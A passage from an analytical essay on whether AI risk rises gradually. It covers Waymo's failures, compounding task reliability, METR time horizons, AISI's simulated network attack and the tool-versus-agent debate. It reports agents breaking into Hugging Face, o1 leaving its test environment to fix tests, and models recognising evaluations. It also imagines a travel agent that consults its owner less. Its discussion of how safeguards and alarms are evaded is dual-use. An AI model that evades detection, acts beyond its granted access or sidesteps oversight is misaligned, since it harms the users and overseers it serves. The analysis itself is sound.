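People also pass stopped school buses, and in the Austin incident five other vehicles drove past the same bus. Waymo's case is different because the problem continued after a repair to the whole fleet. Police can't expect a fine for one driver to improve everyone else's driving, but Waymo can update every car at once, which should be a great advantage. However, a correction to a trained model may not cover every form of the problem, as with the refund model that kept granting refunds in response to legal threats. Updating the car's software also would not have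 corrected the agent in Michigan.

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, groups of Waymos sat motionless at junctions where the traffic lights had gone out, a failure that human drivers would be very unlikely to cause. Thubron notes in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* that the cars were following the standard procedure of treating a dark light as a four-way stop. Waymo later explained that its cars sometimes request confirmation from remote staff at such junctions, and that so many requests arrived at once that responses were delayed.

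Suppose that during a blackout, 700 cars request help in the same minute, 70 agents are free, and each request takes 30 seconds. The last car waits five minutes for its answer, and it may have to ask again at the next dark traffic light. Seventy agents would be plenty on a normal evening, when requests come in one by one. A blackout may also confuse human drivers, but they don't all wait for advice from the same few people.

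A crash in January 2026 is harder to classify. A child ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked to 6 mph before hitting her. She had minor injuries. Waymo said that, according to a peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Since the energy of a collision grows with the square of speed, a crash at 14 mph would have had more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

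But this comparison assumes that the human would have been in the same situation as the car. The car may well have reacted faster than a human would, but anticipated less. BGR raises the possibility that a person would have been more cautious to begin with. A driver who saw children arriving at school and a tall vehicle blocking the view might already have slowed to 10 mph.

### Why it took two decades

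Engineers spent more than twenty years getting from early driverless cars to services like Waymo's. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the delay to the need to learn on real roads. A better car can drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, which engineers use to improve it again, but safety limited how much they could expand the driving in each round. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever mistakes are costly and the work is hard to simulate. This is one of their main reasons for thinking that AI will change the economy slowly.

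The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect AI to advance much faster, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. Any limit on how fast driving can be learned must therefore be high. The group argues that driverless cars took so long because their software learned much less from each mile than a person does. It sees no reason why future AI systems couldn't match or exceed human efficiency. If they did, the twenty years that driverless cars took would be a poor guide to how long the next application will take.

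The forecasters are right that the delay was not an inherent part of learning to drive. A teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do, but a general AI system might also start with a good deal of knowledge from earlier training. The teenager's experience therefore gives little support to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

However, a program that learned to drive safely in twenty hours would still have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to show, by the method above, that its death rate is low. The number of miles depends on how rare deaths are, not on how quickly the program learned. We let teenagers drive after a short test partly because we have a century of experience with how people who pass it go on to drive, but we have no such experience with a new kind of driver.

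So better data efficiency could considerably shorten the development of the next driverless system without much reducing the time needed to prove it safe. The forecasters still have a strong reply, because companies and governments don't have to wait for proof. Waymo carried passengers for years before it could have met the 275-million-mile standard. The delay caused by proving safety therefore depends partly on how much evidence people insist on, and a company racing its competitors may insist on less.

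### What the passenger can't see

None of the seven companies would tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often its remote staff help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, though it said requests per mile had fallen over time. Markey's office has announced a bill that would set standards for remote assistance and require companies to report on it.

Waymo's other figures give an upper limit on how much these agents help. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. In February Waymo was giving about 400,000 paid rides a week, so each ride got at most one minute and 46 seconds of agent time on average. The agents can't be doing most of the driving, but they could be answering several short questions on every ride or one on every tenth ride, and the public can't tell which.

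Premise 2 holds up well here when judged by outcomes. Driverless services have come close to human ones, and Waymo does better than the average driver on most measured kinds of crash. But the cars and their remote staff produce that result together, just as a call centre could have contributed to a successful Duplex booking. A service can therefore match human outcomes while people still do some of the work out of sight.

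This may not matter to the man going home, who wants to arrive safely and is better served by a service that asks for help when unsure than by one that guesses. It matters more to anyone using his ride to judge what AI can do alone, or how it would cope in an emergency. The blackout showed that a service can perform well every ordinary night and still rely on help that runs short when the whole fleet needs it at once.

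## Can a small gain in capability bring a large change in risk?

Phone assistants and driverless taxis have mostly improved a little at a time, and no single improvement seems to have made them suddenly dangerous. The third premise of the continuity argument is that this pattern holds for AI in general, so that small steps in capability bring small steps in risk. People often make the very old mistake of inferring a stronger claim from this, that if every step is harmless, all the steps together must be harmless too.

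### The heap paradox

One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding a single grain to something that isn't a heap never seems to turn it into one. But if we keep applying this rule, we must conclude that ten thousand grains aren't a heap either. Ancient writers credited this puzzle, the heap paradox, to Eubulides of Miletus, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC.

The reassuring argument about AI has the same form. Today's model is safe enough, and if a model is safe enough, so is one that is very slightly more capable. Therefore every future model is safe enough, however many steps away it is.

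Philosophers disagree about where the paradox goes wrong. Some think a heap begins at an exact number of grains, although nobody can know which. Others think "this is a heap" becomes true by degrees, so each step of the argument is slightly less than true and the small errors add up. But almost everyone agrees that ten thousand grains can make a heap, so we can reject the argument without finding the grain that made the difference.

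Reviewers can miss a large rise in risk if they compare each update to a model only with the one before it. Suppose a company releases 50 updates, and each raises the yearly chance of a serious accident by a tenth of a percentage point. A reviewer could reasonably approve any one of them, since nobody could measure so small an increase. But after all 50, the yearly chance has risen by five percentage points.

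A defender of the premise can accept all of this, because the premise is consistent with growing risk, and a society that tracks the total risk can decide when to stop. It is harder to say whether a single small gain in capability can by itself cause a large increase in risk.

### A hundred steps in a row

Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the task. The task then succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 99 per cent of steps right completes a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time. If it gets 99.9 per cent right, it completes the task about 90 per cent of the time.

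An agent that completes each step with probability p has a 50 per cent chance of finishing a task of n steps when pⁿ = 0.5, or n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p. That is about 69 steps at 99 per cent reliability per step and about 693 at 99.9 per cent.

| Success per step | 100-step task succeeds | Longest task done half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 steps |
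| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps |

Whether a gain in capability looks small depends partly on what we measure. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent of steps done correctly could be called a large gain, because it removes nine errors in ten, and when errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task an agent can complete. But a test that reports the share of steps done correctly would show a gain of less than one percentage point.

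The same gain also makes a much bigger difference on long tasks than on short ones. Changing a restaurant booking might take five steps, so an assistant that went from 99 to 99.9 per cent reliability per step would improve from about 95 successful calls in 100 to more than 99, and diners might barely notice. On a task of 1,000 steps, the same gain raises the chance of success from about one in 23,000 to 37 per cent. Short everyday services therefore show little of the change. The arithmetic is the same whether the long task is building a website or breaking into a bank.

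### When steps are not alike

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one, but real agents do recover. If an agent notices and repairs nine of every ten mistakes, a step that goes wrong 1 per cent of the time ruins the task only 0.1 per cent of the time. This has the same benefit as raising the reliability of each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent, even though the agent makes as many mistakes as before.

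An agent can also retry a task after failing. If it has a 37 per cent chance of completing the task on each attempt, it has about a 75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. The higher figure is the relevant one for a thief who loses nothing when an attempt fails.

The effect is weaker when errors cluster in particular tasks. If a model gets every step right on 99 tasks in 100 and every step wrong on the other one, its average success per step is 99 per cent, and it also completes 99 per cent of 100-step tasks. Raising the average to 99.9 per cent would add less than one percentage point to the completion rate. Retrying a failed task wouldn't help.

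Actual models seem to fall between these extremes. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tests each model six times on every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

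Steps also differ in difficulty. If an agent has a 99.99 per cent chance of completing each of 99 easy steps but only a 10 per cent chance of completing one hard step, it completes the task just under 10 per cent of the time. Making the easy steps perfect would add about a tenth of a percentage point, while raising the hard step to 90 per cent would raise its success rate on the whole task to about 89 per cent.

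### Obstacles in series

Many dangerous acts include a hard step that somebody added deliberately. For example, banks call customers back on a known number. A fraudster's AI system might imitate the customer, answer the security questions and win over the clerk, but still steal nothing because it can't intercept the call. If it then learned to divert phone calls, it could suddenly use all those other skills to steal money, even though tests of its voice and conversation would show no change.

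Layers of safeguards can weaken in a similar way. Suppose three independent safeguards each stop 90 per cent of attempts, and an attempt does harm only if it gets past all three. One attempt in a thousand then succeeds. If a more capable model reduces each safeguard's success rate to 80 per cent, eight in a thousand succeed, although an auditor who checked the safeguards separately would report only a modest decline in each. If the safeguards share a weakness, a single method may get past all three.

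This structure also helps defenders, because an attack that needs every step to work fails if they block any one. A company can use AI to look for the flaw an attack relies on, and repairing it can bring the attacker's success rate back to zero. The risk can therefore fall as abruptly as it rose, if the company finds the flaw in time.

### A simulated attack and a steady index

The clearest example so far is in computer security. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models on a simulated network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. At first, no model completed the attack. In April 2026, AISI reported that a model had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and by May the figure was 6 of 10.

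By this formula, the underlying change could have been modest. If the 32 steps were equally hard, an agent that got 91 per cent of them right would finish about one attempt in 20, so it would probably fail in all ten attempts. At 96.3 per cent it would finish three in ten, and at 98.4 per cent six in ten. These percentages are illustrative, not AISI measurements, and the real steps surely differ in difficulty.

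The apparent doubling could also be luck, because ten attempts are very few. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 11 to 60 per cent for April and from about 31 to 83 per cent for May. The change from no complete attacks to some is harder to dismiss, since a single complete attack shows that a model can do it.

General measures of capability rose much more evenly. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by little more than a point a month. Epoch estimates growth of 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site ixbt's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

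OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the company began releasing in September, scored 166. In Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reports scores of 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were at the top.

The index rises evenly partly because of its scale. Ramez Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the index is meant to reflect exponential growth. He cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to a doubling in the length of task a model completes 80 per cent of the time. By that rule, a rise of 14 points a year means models complete tasks about seven times as long each year, and a rise of 16.4 points means nearly ten times as long. A straight line on the index can therefore represent a very steep rise in the length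 of tasks models can complete.

The index may also overstate how broad the progress is. Epoch AI found that several measures began rising faster around 2024, when companies released "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. It warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose results are hard to check.

AISI's result is weaker evidence about companies that actively defend themselves. A mistake may only slow an agent down on a practice network, but on a monitored one it may alert staff who shut the attack down. If the agent that finishes six attempts in ten also had a 5 per cent chance at every step of setting off an alarm that ends the attack, its success rate would fall to about 12 per cent.

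So the difference between test ranges and defended systems is large. But a small improvement in avoiding alarms would also greatly increase the agent's chance of success. If its chance of detection fell from 5 to 1 per cent per step, its success rate would rise from 12 to about 43 per cent. Even at 12 per cent, a criminal who attacked a hundred companies could expect to get into about a dozen. OpenAI's own agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, in July 2026.

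### How long a task can a model finish?

Because success on long tasks is so sensitive to small gains in capability, task length is a natural way to track progress. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve relating each model's success to the time the people took. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

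*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) gives METR's horizons as 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a horizon of about 4.9 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

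Those two intervals overlap so much that we can't tell whether Opus 4.6 was a leap or ordinary progress. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The upper limit was so high because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, and METR can't find the limit of a model's ability without tasks that the model fails. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

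The measure is more stable at lower values. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks and re-estimated 14 models, and most of the new estimates fell within the earlier intervals.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and used much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. However, most of the human completion times are now estimates, so the new figures extend the chart but don't make it much more certain.

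Even when a model's time horizon doubles at a steady rate, its progress on a particular task can look abrupt. Suppose an attack takes an expert 20 hours, and a model is equally likely to fail in each hour of that work. With a five-hour horizon, the model succeeds about 6 per cent of the time, because it has to get through four five-hour stretches and has a 50 per cent chance of getting through each. With a ten-hour horizon it succeeds 25 per cent of the time, and with a 20-hour horizon 50 per cent. At METR's latest rate, going from 6 to 50 per cent would take just over seven months.

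Critics doubt that these hours mean much outside the tests. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points to differences between the tests and real work that METR itself listed. A computer scores the tasks, models don't have to work with or against other agents, and few tasks penalize mistakes. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in the May 2025 essay *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into the tasks but objects to ranking them by how long people take to do them.

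Evidence from offices supports the critics on how capable the models are. Naam estimates that models reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Predictions from METR's chart and the capability index were 41 and 33 times longer. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee.

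Success on real work is nevertheless rising quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the estimated success rate of the company's agents rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on those that take four to eight hours. According to ixbt, OpenAI acknowledges that some of this rise may reflect changes in which tasks staff gave the agents.

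These figures also allow a rough check of the assumption that errors are independent. If they were, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so 46 per cent should fall to about 21 per cent. The longer tasks actually had a success rate of 35 per cent. The two groups may contain different kinds of work, but the result suggests that length matters less than the simple formula implies, either because agents recover from some mistakes or because their mistakes cluster.

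This gap between tests and offices is more reassuring for some tasks than for others. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Progress has been faster in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Much of hacking is similar, because it is easy to check whether a program has got into a machine. Weak judgement is therefore a better reason to doubt that AI will soon run a research group than to doubt that it can attack a network.

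### Where companies draw the line

There is no natural point at which grains of sand become a heap, but someone who has to decide when to stop adding sand can choose one. Drink-driving laws set a limit in the same way. A driver just over the limit is hardly drunker than one just under it, but police could not enforce a rule that only banned driving after drinking "too much".

AI companies set similar limits for dangerous capabilities. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model counts as "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model can count as "Critical" by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a High model, and while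 still developing a Critical one.

A gradual rise in capability was enough to take OpenAI's models from High to Critical in seven months. OpenAI first treated a release as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution, according to its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. In September it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model, in "Path to Astra". At the pace of the capability index, seven months adds eight to ten points, which by Naam's rule of thumb means tasks three or four times as long.

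According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's November system card rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical in cybersecurity. Astra also became the first model OpenAI has released at the High level for AI self-improvement, while Sol did not reach that level.

A change of label can make progress look more sudden than it was, since two models on either side of a line may be almost equally capable. The label matters mainly because it obliges the company to act. Labelling a model correctly also depends on tests that can show which side of the line it is on. As Mowshowitz notes, the November card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the company may misjudge what the model can do.

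### The case against thresholds

In "AGI is not a milestone", an essay in AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI has any threshold at which its effects suddenly change. They contrast artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches or beats people at a wide range of tasks, with the atomic bomb. The first nuclear explosion was unmistakable, and the bomb quickly affected the war and world politics. With AGI, they expect that no particular level of capability will stand out when a company reaches it, and that reaching it will have little immediate effect.

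One of their reasons is that diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and institutions, takes time. A better model changes the economy only after businesses have built products around it, trained their staff and reorganised their work, and after laws and customs have adapted. Their other reason is that a system's capability doesn't by itself give it power, and businesses have strong incentives not to release systems without adequate oversight.

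This argument is convincing about AGI as a single dividing line. If experts can argue over whether a model from 2025 had already crossed that line, AGI is a poor trigger for emergency plans. But a 32-step attack has a definite end, and whether a model can reach it doesn't depend on how general intelligence is defined.

Slow diffusion also delays the benefits of AI more than it protects us from attackers. A hospital that wants to use a new model has to satisfy its regulators and retrain its nurses. A criminal gang has practical problems too, such as moving stolen money, but it has far fewer people to persuade. AI Snake Oil also argues that the capabilities themselves spread quickly. In 2025 it estimated that Chinese companies were at most six to twelve months behind the leading American ones. If that is still roughly right, a company that restricts access to a Critical model may give defenders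 no more than a year before somebody else has a similar one.

Marcus made a different objection in May 2026, pointing out that Claude Mythos Preview was near the existing trend. This is good evidence against the view that the model was a sudden jump in capability, but it gives less support to the premise that small steps in capability bring small steps in risk. AISI recorded the first complete attacks on its simulated network that spring. If complete attacks became possible while capability stayed near its trend, then staying near the trend doesn't guarantee that risk will change gradually.

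The sceptics find better support in history. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. A jump in computer chess in 2007 equalled a little over five years. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare in any technology, and AI Impacts had verified only around five of them.

AI Impacts leaves out measures that start from zero, because every new product creates such a measure. When the first Xootr scooter was made, the number in the world went from zero to one. That was infinitely more progress than in all earlier history, but it was unimportant. A sceptic could dismiss the first complete attack in a simulation for the same reason. AI Impacts argues that if such a change were important, some broader measure that people already tracked would jump too. For hacking, that measure might be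 the money companies lose to attacks.

This is a reasonable test for everyday harm, and anyone who says AI has transformed cybercrime should be able to meet it. It is much less useful for catastrophes, because the broader measure would jump only after the disaster.

AI Impacts also doubts that being easy to copy makes AI special. All software is easy to copy, and a new audio player changes little because it replaces one that was almost as good. But an agent that completes an attack three times in ten may replace one that always got close and never finished. Ten thousand copies of the new agent could complete about 3,000 attacks, while the same number of copies of the old one would complete none. AI Impacts grants that copying can amplify an existing jump, and an attack with a fixed last obstacle can produce a jump in completed attacks even when capability has risen smoothly.

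Narayanan and Kapoor allow for one exception, AI that improves itself. They doubt that this improvement will be unlimited, but they accept that they could be wrong and that the result might include "some discontinuities in impact". They therefore want early-warning systems for self-improvement. Such systems would have to track figures like the one in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), which reports METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

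## Does a better assistant remain a tool?

As AI models become able to finish longer tasks, people have reason to hand more work over to them. According to the fourth premise of the continuity argument, this needn't worry anyone, because a better assistant is still a tool. The premise is much easier to defend if "better" only means more accurate at the job the assistant already does than if it also means taking on more of the job.

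### Advice without action

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) makes the best-known case for keeping AI a tool. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote it to explain why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute. The institute studied how to give an AI far more intelligent than people a set of goals that would be good for humanity. Karnofsky thought that if the institute ever switched on such an AI, the chance of disaster would be over 90 per cent, even if a hundred brilliant people had checked the design. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can try them out and adjust them.

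Karnofsky proposed "tool AI" instead, with Google Maps as his example. Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. In Karnofsky's account, a tool calculates which action would most increase some quantity, given the data it already has, and then summarises the calculation for the user. An agent makes the same calculation but then carries out the action. A programmer who can separate the calculation from the action can therefore build a tool instead of an agent. Karnofsky expected a very intelligent tool to be extremely useful and much safer, because people could inspect its reasoning and it would have no reason to trick them.

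Some people objected that even a tool would have to gather information, which is a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that the tool could work from a fixed dataset and recommend collecting more. People could stop reviewing a particular step once it had worked well for long enough.

By Karnofsky's standard, many of the systems in this debate aren't tools. A phone assistant that moves a restaurant booking and a driverless taxi both carry out actions. Karnofsky's tool is safe because a person decides whether to act on each suggestion, so a business that removes this person needs some other protection.

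### Services with limits

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives a broader account of how AI could stay a tool, even if some systems act. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, objected to the common picture of advanced AI as a single mind with its own goals. He proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services, in which many systems each do a particular kind of job and agents are one product among many. One service would be developing new services, so together they could eventually do almost anything people wanted at a superhuman level.

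Drexler's favourite example is translation. A superhuman translator would benefit from a deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering. But however much it knew, its job would be to translate a text, and the job would end when the translation was finished. Acquiring money or avoiding shutdown wouldn't improve the translation.

This is Drexler's answer to instrumental convergence, the argument that very different goals would give an AI the same reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources, since both help with almost any long-term project. He accepts the argument for goals that are indefinite in scope and duration, but he thinks nearly all practical tasks have limits, or that people can easily give them limits.

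For a flight booking, the task could be one return flight to Lisbon, with no hotels or other trips. The resources could be £250 and access to three airlines' websites. The time limit could be six o'clock this evening, after which the system stops and keeps no memory of the job. Drexler adds that developers should penalise resource use and side effects when they train a system. Training it harder would then make it narrower, much as designing a car for racing makes it unsuitable for carrying many passengers.

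Engineers can set many of these limits without understanding the model's learned behaviour. For example, a model can't reveal a password it never received. The code that blocked late refunds didn't require that understanding either.

Drexler also describes a case in which the limits are missing. Suppose someone trains a system by trial and error, gives it full access to the internet, and sets it the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet that a share price will fall and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to make it fall. No amount of money would complete this task, and the objective doesn't rule out any way of getting more.

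After GPT-4 appeared in 2023, Drexler revisited his report. He thought the services model still fitted reality quite well, but language models had surprised him. He had imagined a specialised system for each job, and now a single general model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. Developers could still confine such a model to a narrow role, but they could also turn it into a general agent more easily than he had expected. He thought they probably would, although he still saw little extra value in it. It worried him that a model able to imitate many kinds of people could also act out the worst kind of agent.

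Language models also weaken the comparison with a racing car. A company that uses a language model to sell flights hasn't removed the model's ability to write code or persuade people, so it can't count on the model being incompetent at everything else. It has to limit the model mainly by restricting what the model can access and how long it runs.

### One traveller, three assistants

Suppose a consultant flies 30 times a year and tries three assistants, all running on the same language model. The first suggests flights, the second books them, and the third has instructions to keep her travel costs down all year.

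| | Suggests flights | Books a flight | Keeps costs down all year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Fares and timetables | Also her bank card and passport details | Also her email, calendar and existing bookings |
| Duration | About a minute | Until it has bought the ticket | Twelve months |
| Discretion | How to rank the flights | Which flight to buy within her limits | What counts as a saving and how to achieve it |
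| Her chance to object | Before anything happens | Before payment, if it asks her | Often only after she finds out |

If the suggesting assistant confuses two dates, she gets a bad list and will probably notice. Although the model is no less accurate than before, the same mistake by the booking assistant could cost her £240 for a ticket she can't return, because the assistant can now charge her bank card.

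The year-round assistant is an agent, and most of what it adds is discretion. It could save money by choosing earlier flights. It could also buy tickets that connect through the city she is visiting and leave the last leg unused, which many airlines forbid. It could move her client meetings to cheaper days. She would spend least by never traveling, so it might decline an invitation to her sister's wedding. If she tends to pick more expensive flights when it consults her, it could cut costs by consulting her less. A sensible human assistant would know not to do most of this, and a good agent might too, but the instruction doesn't rule it out.

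If the agent reconsiders each trip four times a day for the 60 days before departure, it makes 7,200 decisions a year. Approving every one, at 30 seconds each, would take her 60 hours. If she reviews none of them and the agent is wrong one time in a hundred, it will make 72 mistakes a year.

Drexler's approach would divide the year into 30 separate jobs, each with a budget, a list of permitted changes and an end date. This removes most of the strange possibilities, including the declined wedding. She would lose any savings that depend on planning the whole year together, such as combining two trips to the same city. That seems a worthwhile trade-off for most travellers, though a company with 5,000 travelling employees might disagree.

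### The hidden work in giving advice

Even the assistant that only suggests flights may be harder to make safe than it looks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, made this point about tools in general in his answer to Karnofsky, *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012). He argued that Karnofsky had left four hard parts unexplained: understanding what the user wants, predicting the consequences of actions, searching for a good plan, and explaining that plan to the user, which is harder than it sounds.

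A driver can understand a route on a map, but if an AI recommends a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, people may have no way to check that it will work. A chess computer's full reason for a move can be a tree of billions of positions. Programmers therefore have to define a good explanation precisely enough for a machine to look for one. If they score explanations by how well things turn out for the user, a false explanation could score higher than a true one. If they score them by the accuracy of the predictions, a gloomy prediction could score well because it caused the bad outcome. Similarly, a flight assistant that its makers judge by money saved might score higher if it doesn't mention a nine-hour wait in Frankfurt.

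Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim that software naturally gives advice. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without anyone's approval, and people mostly notice the small part of software that they interact with. He seems right about the history, which counts against expecting AI to remain advisory by default. But this does little to show that acting is dangerous. A fuel controller is a bounded service that acts thousands of times an hour, and its task is so narrow that it has never threatened anyone's control over the car.

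A short post, *Tools want to become agents*, raises a different difficulty. Someone who asks a tool for the best plan wants one that makes good use of everything she has, including the tool itself. So if our consultant asks how to spend less on travel, the best honest answer may be to give the assistant her bank card and let it watch the fares. She can still refuse, but the advice may well be good, in which case refusing it will cost her money.

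### Why people give tools more to do

The independent writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that people won't keep refusing to let their assistants act. His economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that speeding up one part of a process can save no more time than that part takes. If an assistant finds flights in one minute and the consultant spends ten minutes comparing them and paying, an instantaneous assistant would cut the total from eleven minutes to ten. Letting it book would cut the total to one. As the assistant gets faster, the consultant accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay. She also wants to be in Lisbon, and even an excellent list of flights is a poor substitute for that.

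The person checking the work may also add less as the machine improves. Gwern points to "advanced chess", in which people compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. By about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Similarly, a traveller who approves every suggestion without reading it slows the process down without making it much safer.

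His other argument is that systems learn more when they can act. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional strength by learning to predict the moves in human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself. A robot arm that only studied recordings of random movements would probably never see a successful grip, but one that can try, fail and adjust can gradually learn to hold a cup. Gwern also gives a brief proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it can do what a tool does whenever acting doesn't help.

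As Gwern acknowledges, that proof assumes the agent has learned when to do nothing, and whether it will learn this is a large part of what people worry about. The learning argument also uses "action" very broadly. Many of his examples take place inside the computer, such as choosing which part of an image to examine closely or which examples to train on next. These choices can make a translator much better without giving it access to anything, and it would still stop at the end of the text. Even AlphaGo only changed the positions on Go boards. So the argument gives companies a good reason to train models by letting them act in practice environments, but a weaker reason to let the finished product act in the world.

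Language models acquired a great deal of general ability by predicting existing text, which suggests that a system can become capable without acting. But that text is full of people pursuing goals, and Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could imitate agents after being trained only to predict text.

The economic argument has held up better. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, observes that AI companies are building agents because their customers want them. It also claims that models become more driven as companies train them to be more effective, and cites a case in which OpenAI's o1 model left its test environment to fix broken tests. Nobody disputes that companies sell agents, but anecdotes like this one are weak evidence that training generally makes models more driven.

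Karnofsky considered that somebody might build an agent to get ahead of rivals. He thought such a programmer would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of shortsighted greed, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He was discussing AI far more powerful than today's. Still, companies released agents as ordinary commercial products, with advertising and monthly subscriptions, and it is difficult to design security measures against a product that most of the industry sells.

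He later wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) that he had once assumed experts had strong reasons not to worry about advanced AI, probably including the difference between tools and agents. He had since concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. He no longer took experts' silence as support for the claim that tools are safer, but he didn't withdraw the claim itself.

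Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents in some areas, so premise 4 is partly a prediction about what people will choose. An assistant that suggests flights could keep improving and remain a tool if its owner never gave it more to do, but she will be tempted to give it more as it improves.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can resist this temptation where it matters. They object that many warnings about advanced AI assume that capability brings power. The consultant's three assistants show that this is a mistake, because they are equally capable but have very different amounts of power. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can withhold power from an AI system however capable it is, and that safety policy should focus on doing so. They also expect people to give systems access gradually, as the systems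 prove reliable. An agent that follows instructions absurdly literally should therefore fail at small jobs long before anyone trusts it with important ones.

Their claim is plainly true in some cases. For example, a model on a disconnected computer in a locked room can change very little, however capable it is.

However, a system's power depends on both its authority and its access. The consultant withholds authority by not giving the assistant permission to use her card, but she withholds access only if the card details are somewhere the assistant can't reach. Getting better at finding security flaws, unlike getting better at translation, helps a model get past a password and may give it access that nobody granted. The claim that people can withhold power at any level of capability is therefore weakest for finding security flaws, the capability that AI companies were testing most nervously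 in 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably reply that defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, and that a sensible company doesn't rely on a single barrier. But withholding power then becomes a continuing contest rather than a single decision, and a company can lose that contest through ordinary carelessness.

### The Hugging Face break-in

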